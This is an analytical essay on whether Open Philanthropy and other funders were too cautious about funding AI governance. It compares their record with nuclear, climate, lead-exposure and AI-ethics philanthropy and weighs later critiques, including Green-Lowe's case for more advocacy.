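The MacArthur Foundation took up the subject at about the same time. In *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, Benedict, Platz and Schlater describe a field that many young people had avoided since the Vietnam War and that focused mostly on deterrence. MacArthur paid for fellowships for students, journalists and independent analysts. Board member Jerry Wiesner hoped the newcomers would ask established scholars "rude questions". In 1984 the foundation gave Harvard's Belfer Center some of its first funding.

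Neither foundation could have known which policy this work would lead to. Specialists in the 1980s disagreed about whether more American weapons would prevent a war or provoke one, a dispute much like the one over whether AI regulation would do good or harm. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse so soon. David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, later recalled telling Mikhail Gorbachev in 1988 that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century. Senator Nunn, who was there, thought Hamburg might have been a little optimistic.

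*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a case study published by Open Philanthropy, traces the path from the grants to the law. Between 1984 and 1989, MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, the last for $5 million over five years. With support from Carnegie as well, researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford developed the idea that the superpowers should help each other secure their weapons. After a coup against Gorbachev failed in August 1991, Ashton Carter's team at Harvard studied what would happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke apart.

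The final steps took a month:

- 13 November 1991: Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a plan for aid to the Soviet Union after strong opposition in Congress.
- 19 November: Hamburg brings Carter and two colleagues to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter stays behind with the senators' aides to start drafting a new bill.
- 21 November: Carter repeats his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators.
- 25 November: The Senate approves the bill by 86 votes to 8.
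- 12 December: President George H. W. Bush signs it.

Congress let the Pentagon move $400 million to the programme in its first year, according to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a briefing critical of the law. That was more than three times what Carnegie Corporation of New York spent on all its projects related to the Soviet Union and Russia in the 1980s and 1990s.

Several things besides Carter's briefing may have helped the second bill succeed. Lugar, a Republican, had joined the effort after the first bill, the new bill was narrower, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Nunn was also worried about the weapons before he saw the Harvard study. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the foundations, though almost certainly later. Even a short delay could have been dangerous, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December.

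The foundations' main contribution was to prepare the experts and the senators to work together. Carter and William Perry of Stanford had often met Nunn and Lugar at events that Carnegie paid for. The bill took only days to write, partly because Nunn's staff had a failed version to work from. Open Philanthropy's field-building similarly included research centres and seminars for congressional staff, but Carnegie could recruit from an established field. Perry, for example, had already served in government. The eight years between the first grants and the law may overstate how long the preparation took, since the experts could have been ready well before the crisis.

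Even this success is partly disputed. The programme helped Ukraine give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and in 2023, after Russia's invasion, Bill Clinton said he felt terrible about having persuaded it to do so. Others reply that Ukraine could not afford to maintain the weapons and that the world was safer without them. Thirty years of evidence have not settled whether this part of the programme did good or harm.

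The expertise has also been hard to sustain. MacArthur was the largest foundation left in the field when it ended its nuclear programme in 2024, earlier than it had planned. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges that the foundation left at a "sensitive moment", with global risks rising. Nearly half of the core organisations it had supported found some replacement funding, but most still worried about keeping up their work.

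### A confident plan for the climate

In 2007, climate funders had the clarity about goals that Muehlhauser's team would later lack. They knew they wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and six foundations sponsored a report on how to do it, California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). *Design to Win* urged philanthropists to triple their annual spending on climate and energy, from $210 million to more than $600 million (Nisbet, *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, 2018).

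A year later the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations pledged more than $1 billion over five years and created the ClimateWorks Foundation to direct the money. Hewlett's share was $500 million, its largest grant ever, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. The consultancy McKinsey received nearly $45 million, mainly for working out a strategy. For the plan, which became known as the "Sudoku", McKinsey divided the problem into a grid of six regions and five economic sectors and estimated how far emissions could fall in each of the thirty squares.

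Nisbet found that the funders behind this strategy gave out more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011. Just 25 groups, nearly all professional national organisations, received over half of it. They pursued a price on carbon, more renewable energy, an international agreement and the closure of coal plants. Little money went to nuclear power, carbon capture or preparing for a warmer climate, and very few grants paid for grassroots organising.

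The two biggest campaigns soon failed. The 2009 Copenhagen summit ended without a binding agreement. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate abandoned it in 2010 without a vote.

Hewlett and Packard then commissioned an unusually frank case study of ClimateWorks. Gayle Peterson, who wrote the study, called the organisation "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) reports that the study criticised ClimateWorks for lacking a clear structure, failing to attract other funders, taking advice poorly, and using a technical approach that left too little room for changing attitudes and outside events.

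ClimateWorks Foundation (2011) reported that an outside review credited its network with contributing to policies that would cut emissions by about 3 billion tonnes a year by 2020 if governments fully carried them out. That is about 6% of the nearly 50 billion tonnes the world was emitting each year by the late 2010s. But governments do not always fully carry out their policies, and the network was one of many influences on them.

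Critics drew different lessons from the failure in the Senate:

- **Too little public support.** Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, argued that reformers had relied on negotiation among insiders and needed organised supporters across the country.
- **Too few technologies.** Some analysts thought that neglecting nuclear power and carbon capture had made a deal with conservatives harder.
- **Too much central planning.** Others wanted foundations to spread their bets over more organisations and strategies, because nobody understood the system well enough to design a single solution.

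Lack of money is a less convincing explanation. National environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy policy in 2009, according to *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011). Bartosiewicz and Miley report that their opponents, the interests that had defeated an energy tax in 1993, had spent more than $3 billion on lobbying since then, though that sum covers many years and presumably many other subjects.

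By 2018, climate foundations had drawn opposite lessons from a large and well-studied failure. *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018) describes some that funded liberal activists against pipelines and others that courted Republicans, whom the pipeline campaigns put off. Trying a policy and studying its failure had not settled what these funders should do next.

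The original plan had also missed important developments. Cheap natural gas from fracking made old coal plants expensive to run, which helped the campaign to close them, though the funders had paid for little work on gas. In 2017, ClimateWorks changed its goal from finding the largest possible emissions cuts by 2030 to reaching net zero emissions by 2050. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president, said the new target exposed whole areas the funders had neglected, and ClimateWorks began to fund carbon removal.

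None of this means the funders should have waited in 2008. Annual philanthropic giving to limit climate change quadrupled over the next twelve years, and ClimateWorks reorganised to help donors learn from one another. In 2022 Congress passed a large climate law that relied on clean energy subsidies instead of a cap, though it cut back many of the subsidies in 2025. The lesson for AI funders is more about concentration than about waiting. A funder can have the right aim, spend generously and still fail because most of its grantees depend on the same political strategy.

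### Lead exposure, a delay at Open Philanthropy

About half of the children in low- and middle-income countries have enough lead in their blood for the World Health Organization to recommend action. In his March 2024 review, Berger described how long Open Philanthropy took to respond.

Open Philanthropy first considered lead exposure in 2019, when GiveWell made a grant for it. It commissioned a report from Rethink Priorities, which came out in 2021, and then left the field to GiveWell because it thought GiveWell "had it covered". James Snowden, who had led GiveWell's work on lead, moved to Open Philanthropy in July 2022 and was to bring those grants with him. Over the next nine months, his new colleagues studied the size of the problem, the effects of lead on health and intelligence, how the cause compared with others and how to staff the work, and each study supported going ahead.

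In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to run the programme. It held off again because it was still reviewing how to divide its money after the fall in its assets and the collapse of FTX. Six months later it gave lead its own budget. Between the report and that decision, it made only three grants related to lead.

Berger thought each decision had seemed reasonable on its own, but together they produced a "painfully long delay". He called the repeated choice to gather more information an understandable mistake. He thought the organisation should have funded the best projects it could see while it kept investigating, even if it might later have had to cut back.

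The lead case is weaker evidence about AI governance than it looks, because nobody at Open Philanthropy doubted that less lead poisoning would be good. The staff wanted to know how large the benefit was, whether another funder would provide the money and what they could afford. Research on lead could change how much to spend but was very unlikely to reveal that the goal was harmful. Starting too early would probably have wasted some money, whereas a premature AI law could make a catastrophe more likely.

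The case bears more directly on low-risk jobs in AI governance, such as surveying specialists or listing possible US policies. Such jobs could go undone for years even if every decision along the way was reasonable. Delay may also have mattered less for lead, because GiveWell was already funding work on it, whereas few donors could have replaced Open Philanthropy in AI governance.

### The funders of AI ethics

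In January 2017 a group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and Hewlett and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. The fund was slightly smaller than the grant Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI two months later.

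These donors also did not know which laws AI would need, but they focused mostly on systems already in use, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of the first grants went to two university centres, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Smaller grants went to groups such as Data & Society and AI Now, a research institute in New York.

Researchers in this field could measure the harms they studied. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Media Lab and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that identify a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and in 2020 Amazon suspended sales of its system to the police.

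People and ideas from the field then reached the federal government. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission hired AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker as an adviser. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights followed in October 2022, almost six years after the fund began. It covered algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the right to have a human reconsider a decision. Biden's executive order took up many of the same concerns a year later. Many other donors, universities and civil rights groups had worked on these subjects, so the fund deserves only a small and uncertain share of the credit.

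The effort also had problems. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, resigned in 2019 over money he had taken from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the lab, argued that companies had promoted talk of ethics to avoid legal limits. The Blueprint was not binding, and Trump later revoked the executive order.

Still, these funders had helped build a group of experts with specific requests before ChatGPT appeared, which weakens any claim that AI policy as a whole was too uncertain to fund in 2017. Their task was easier in one important respect than that of Open Philanthropy, which was trying to prevent harms from systems that did not yet exist. Few people feared that testing hiring software for bias would cause a disaster, and researchers could check whether a remedy worked.

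### What the comparisons can support

| Field | Start | Outcome | Time between them | Main doubt at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | First grants, 1983 | Nunn-Lugar Act, 1991 | 8 years | Which policies made war less likely |
| Climate | ClimateWorks, 2008 | Cap-and-trade bill fails, 2010 | 2 years | Whether the plan would work |
| Lead exposure | Cause first considered, 2019 | Budget of its own, 2023 | 4 years | How much good another funder could do |
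| AI ethics | Fund announced, 2017 | White House Blueprint, 2022 | Almost 6 years | Which rules would prevent unfair treatment |

Only the nuclear funders faced much doubt about whether their favoured policies would help or harm. They responded by paying for research, training and meetings with politicians for years before they had a specific law to support. That gives some support to Open Philanthropy's field-building, and to doing more of it early. It gives much less support to campaigning for a contested AI law in 2018, because the law Carter helped draft addressed a danger that most senators could recognise once he explained it.

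In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained that he used Nunn-Lugar only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. One success is enough to show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. He was not suggesting that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons or that strict arms control for AI was urgent.

Successes like the grants behind Nunn-Lugar may be rare. Carnegie Corporation of New York has made more than 620 grants to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983, worth about $180 million, or roughly $290,000 each, and the Nunn-Lugar grants don't show what the rest achieved. Soskis found the foundations' influence easier to establish for Nunn-Lugar than in the other cases he had looked into, so the evidence about a typical grant is probably worse.

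Funders' own accounts add to the distortion. Benedict, who ran MacArthur's programme for many years, dated the crucial talks with Nunn and Lugar to around 1992, after the act had passed. She also credited the programme with deactivating more than 28,000 Russian warheads, nearly four times the figure Muehlhauser took from an official scorecard. Nisbet points out that foundations and insiders produce most of the writing on philanthropy, and that many academics and journalists who might criticise foundations depend on them for money. The frank case study of ClimateWorks became public only because WikiLeaks released the hacked emails of one of its board members.

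These habits make bold philanthropy look better than it is and hide the benefits of restraint. If a funder in 1983 turned down a plan that would have made nuclear war more likely, historians would have little reason to look for the refusal, and the funder may never have known that the plan was dangerous.

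## How funders and critics have judged the caution since

In its annual reviews for 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy admitted to several harmful delays but did not list waiting too long for clear policy goals among them. Its leaders have defended the early approach to AI governance. Outside critics disagree about whether the funder did too little or too much in politics.

### What Berger regretted

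In March 2024 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. He said that as AI risk became prominent "over the last couple of years", the organization had too few staff to take up every opportunity. It therefore missed these opportunities in about 2022 and 2023, after Muehlhauser's two posts on unclear goals. Berger blamed a careful hiring process and his own lack of attention, and noted that few experienced people were available to recruit because other funders had neglected these risks.

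Managers could have seen this problem at the time, because their own accounts showed the amount of money per grantmaker growing. But Berger had a reason to stress it, since the same review advertised jobs and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. His verdict would look too harsh if more grantmakers in 2021 would still have found few governance projects worth funding. Nobody can check that, because the governance team held no open call until 2024.

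A year later, Berger judged that the roughly $50 million Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research in 2024 had been too little. He gave three reasons for the slow pace: the organisation had trouble hiring qualified senior people, was disappointed with the results of earlier technical grants, and didn't notice quickly enough that better AI models had made such research more useful. He also thought it had probably been too slow to hire staff for AI information security, such as protecting models from theft. It had recognised early that this work was important, but nobody was clearly responsible for it.

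None of those reasons involves doubt about whether a grant would do harm. Berger called the policy progress of 2024 disappointing, but he did not say that more governance grants would have helped. He called the early investments in field-building "very prescient". He would have less reason for his regret about technical research if the much larger grants of 2025 produced little, and he acknowledged that their results were not yet known.

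Some of the funder's other remarks would fit the dispute over AI policy well but concern different subjects. In discussing Wytham Abbey, the event venue in Oxford, Berger wrote in 2024 that if a funder's expected money halves and none of its past grants then look too generous, it had been spending too timidly. Cari Tuna was talking about lead poisoning when she told Stanford PACS in 2026 that "Uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction".

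### A defence of the early grants

In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen came closer to judging the caution itself. They quoted Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 and presented the early field-building as a response to them.

Berger and Oehlsen's defence justifies the kinds of grants the funder made better than it justifies how much the funder gave. If training specialists was the right response to uncertainty, then uncertainty did not justify training so few. They also left out the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with an account of careful preparation.

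By 2025, both authors knew that AI had advanced quickly and that governments had wanted advice. They were also writing to attract new donors, who would presumably prefer a funder with good early judgment. The early approach would look less like a fitting response to uncertainty if it turned out that staff had rejected capable teams that wanted to draft laws or train officials before 2022.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

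Muehlhauser's own views on goals changed between 2021 and 2023. On 17 April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, recalled his earlier doubts, said that much had changed, and listed 12 policies that he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. They fall into four groups:

- **Models:** control exports of the most capable models, and require a licence to develop them.
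- **Hardware:** put security features on advanced chips, track the chips and license large clusters of them, and make it possible to shut a cluster down quickly.
- **Developers' duties:** protect models from theft, let independent auditors test them, report certain incidents, and face clearer liability for harm.
- **Support for safety:** fund selected safety research and defensive information security, and let companies cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

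In 2020 he had given tighter regulation as an example of a goal that might do good or harm. He now wanted a licensing system, although he thought the United States generally regulated too much. A day after publication, he added as a reason that half of the AI experts who answered a survey had seen a reasonable chance of the technology leading to extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

Muehlhauser thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI down during the most dangerous period than to slow it immediately. This distinction partly avoids the old question of whether AI should arrive sooner or later, because a government that licenses large chip clusters gains the ability to slow AI down without deciding in advance when to use it. A future government might still cause harm by using that power badly.

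He was less uncertain than before, but he still had doubts. He warned that none of the 12 ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that none was detailed enough to put into law immediately. In a footnote he said that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research, but now weakly opposed them because they would probably make powerful AI arrive sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

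Muehlhauser did not explain what had made the 12 goals clearer. If new research had persuaded him, waiting had produced some of the clarity he wanted. But he also said that politics had shifted suddenly and that many people were asking him for ideas, which suggests that he had become more willing to share tentative views. None of the ideas was original to him. Knowing when he first favoured each one would show how much his team had learned by waiting and how much it could have backed in 2021.

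The list was Muehlhauser's personal statement, not Open Philanthropy's position. He also disclosed that he was on Anthropic's board, though he had no shares and received no pay. Licensing would have burdened Anthropic but might also have protected it from new competitors.

### What his team funded afterwards

Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, used *lukeprog's quick takes* to correct misconceptions about his team's grants. He thought the leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, and said that organisations his team supported regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. But he wrote that most of his team's AI funding went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge instead of advocating particular policies, because the team was still very uncertain about how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them.

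He gave much the same explanation in 2020. Twenty months after he published a list of goals he favoured, uncertainty still shaped the grants. This is the best evidence that his change of view in 2023 did not lead to a large shift towards campaigning.

He also warned that people outside Open Philanthropy usually guessed wrong about why it had refused a grant. Some projects suited other donors better. For example, Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, but that his team had found only a few good projects after years of searching.

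A critic commented beneath the note that Muehlhauser's team never met most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the team's own earlier choices. Good Ventures later became open to a wider range of right-of-centre projects. Because it had been reluctant before, some gaps in the grant record reflect what the donors would support, regardless of what Muehlhauser's team had concluded about policy. He depended on those donors' money, so he was not well placed to criticise them.

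Lukeprog called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk in a later note, when the EU's code of practice for AI models was still a draft. He had not listed this among his three bottlenecks in 2021. He now encouraged people who believed superintelligence would kill everyone to argue their case loudly and repeatedly.

He added that loud argument could achieve only so much while evidence of the danger was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. In his view, most practical progress had come from dozens of people working for years, largely out of public view. His examples included the government AI safety institutes, the EU code, companies' safety policies and the chip export controls. Open Philanthropy had supported people involved in several of these, so his account also reflects well on his own grants.

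### The case for more advocacy

The longest case against the funders came in 2025 from Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy and had an obvious stake in the argument. In the first of seven posts, he warned that the center would have to close within 30 days unless new donors came forward, and it closed that year.

The series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, starts from the claim that good policy ideas spread only if somebody explains them to busy lawmakers, finds allies and answers opponents. In the fourth post, "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now", Green-Lowe accepted that deep uncertainty is reasonable while a field is working out its basic concepts. He argued that AI governance had passed that stage and that a merely tentative attitude to most safety policies was no longer appropriate. He therefore mainly criticised how funders behaved from 2023 to 2025, though he also thought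 large-scale lobbying should have started a few years earlier.

He favoured rules that would make a developer consult someone else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a model that cost billions. Muehlhauser had worried that regulation would drive development abroad. He replied that technology companies stay in some of the most expensive parts of the United States, even though moving 100 miles would save them a fortune in rent. If a company credibly threatened to leave, legislators could soften the rule. This is a good reply to the fear that laboratories will relocate. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that American companies stay, slow down and lose ground to foreign competitors, though he argued elsewhere in the series that America would keep its lead under moderate rules.

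Green-Lowe also compared costs and benefits. He estimated that strict rules would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. If they had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life was worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

The benefit is so large that the cost of compliance hardly matters. But if the rules also had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe of that size, the expected harm would cancel the whole benefit. The calculation is a strong answer to people who think regulation is too expensive, but it does little to address Muehlhauser's doubt about whether the net effect would be good.

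Green-Lowe was more persuasive about the drawbacks of delay. He estimated that even a popular bill introduced in May 2025 would not produce working rules until about October 2027. If advocates first needed three years to build support, the rules might not affect companies until 2030. He also doubted that advocates could avoid opposition by waiting, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon already employed 299 federal lobbyists between them, enough to notice any serious bill. And he thought advocates could learn politics only by practising it, so funders would not get skilled advocates by waiting.

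### Three or four researchers for every advocate

To show that funders had neglected advocacy, Green-Lowe searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn for people working on AI governance in the United States and sorted them by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone doing technical research. He also left out his own staff because he expected them to lose their jobs.

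He did not publish the list of names, but he gave enough figures to test some of his choices.

| Who counts | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's own count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With the Center for AI Policy's 10 staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
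| With some credit for researchers' part-time advocacy | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |

So researchers clearly outnumbered advocates, unless many job titles were misleading. Whether that was a mistake depends on how the two kinds of work combine. Green-Lowe compared advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. In this analogy, a surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters, but someone building a house with one friend should have the friend do carpentry too.

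In a simple model, political influence equals A × R^k, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers and k measures how much research helps each advocate. If the total number of people is fixed and everyone costs the same, influence is greatest when R/A equals k. If research has diminishing returns, k is below 1, so advocates should outnumber researchers. With k at 0.5, Green-Lowe's 258 people would divide into 86 researchers and 172 advocates. The actual ratio of researchers to advocates would be best only if k were 3.6, meaning that doubling the number of researchers made each advocate 12 times as effective.

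The formula assumes that research matters only when today's advocates use it, but researchers at CSET took their ideas into government themselves, and companies and official institutes use research without any lobbyist's help. Advocates can also use a good study for years, which is a reason to employ more researchers early and more advocates later. The count is therefore a reasonable criticism of the field in 2025 but a poor guide to what it should have looked like in 2018.

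Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers favoured research because they had been researchers. He reviewed public biographies at five funders, giving partial credit for mixed careers, and found the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and 5 with experience of political advocacy. That fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since a funder that had already decided to support research would also hire researchers.

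*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats the figure of 3.6 but applies it to AI safety in the United States as a whole, although Green-Lowe had excluded technical researchers from it. The post's own evidence is better. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI mentioned a "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks. In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did.

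### Replies to the advocates

Funders who valued advocacy might still have had good reasons not to fund the Center for AI Policy. The center held 406 meetings with congressional staff in about two years, and three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. But it hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early. When several large funders decline the same organisation, a new donor has reason to suspect that they know something unflattering about it. Funders rarely publish such reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was sound or came from a prejudice against lobbying.

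Some funders did support advocacy groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the center more than once, and Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. American tax law also accounts for part of the gap between research and advocacy funding. Charitable foundations and donor-advised funds often can't give to groups whose main work is lobbying, and a charity that lobbies too much may lose its tax-exempt status.

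Muehlhauser's emphasis on quiet work is another reply, but it conflicts with Green-Lowe's case less than it seems to, because meeting congressional staff and editing their bills is also quiet work. By 2025 both agreed that political will was scarce, but they differed over whether more advocates could create it soon or politicians would first need clearer evidence of danger.

Advocates have had much more money since then, with mixed results so far. If that spending leads to a strong federal law, critics will have a better case that funders should have paid for advocacy sooner. A law that made developers less careful, or that moved the most dangerous work elsewhere, would support Muehlhauser's original caution. Neither result would show whether Congress would have listened before ChatGPT.

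### Critics who wanted less influence

Other critics thought these funders had been too bold. *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted part of Muehlhauser's list within days and criticised it. The blogger thought requiring security features on chips would create a "complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and drive a lot of activity underground. He also complained that nobody had ever modelled the fears behind the proposals.

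That last complaint resembles Muehlhauser's position in 2020, since both men wanted better analysis before governments acted. But by 2023 Muehlhauser was ready to recommend policies tentatively without that analysis because the possible harm was so great, while the blogger would have left AI alone. The objection about surveillance would be weakened by trials of chips that can verify their location without revealing what their owners are doing, or by a law limiting such features to large data centres.

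In 2024, Berger answered a different charge, that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate about AI risk. He thought the scrutiny was healthy and said the organisation wanted other funders to join the field. To show how much its grantees disagreed, he noted that one group had found that AI models could help untrained people develop dangerous pathogens, while RAND had found no increase in the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy had also run an essay contest inviting challenges to its views on AI risk, and gave the Forecasting Research Institute a prize for work that strongly contradicted them.

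These examples are good evidence that the funder did not simply pay people to agree with it. They don't fully resolve Deborah Raji's worry about distraction, since two groups can disagree about AI and biological weapons while both draw lawmakers' attention away from biased hiring software. Many of the critics worked on such present-day harms and were competing for the same attention, so they had a stake too. Comparing the AI issues congressional offices worked on before and after the fellows arrived would show whether the funding had changed those offices' priorities.

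If these critics are right, spending more before 2022 would have made the problem worse, because Open Philanthropy would have dominated an even smaller field. Green-Lowe's argument implies instead that the funder gave up influence it should have used. Both could be partly right, since Open Philanthropy paid for many of the experts in Washington but little open campaigning, and so attracted suspicion without building much public support.

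### Coefficient Giving in 2026

In Coefficient Giving's 2026 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the leader of its catastrophic risks team again described the problem much as Karnofsky had ten years earlier, naming staff time as the main constraint. The team had spent part of the spring making its grant process faster and had hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to lead its AI policy work there. Hiring a policy specialist for such a senior job partly answers Green-Lowe's complaint about who makes the decisions.

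The same post praised Muehlhauser and two colleagues for "prescient work" on these problems long before most people noticed them. An employer thanking its staff in a post about expansion is unlikely to discuss what they should have done differently. Still, Muehlhauser's team had clearly chosen the right subject early, whether or not it spent quickly enough.

Berger joined to research global health and was at first somewhat sceptical of the focus on AI, according to Semafor. Redwood Research, which his organisation had helped to start, was one of two main groups that OpenAI called in after the Hugging Face attack. Early funding had produced expertise that a company later needed, but Redwood does technical research, so its success is little help in judging the caution over laws.
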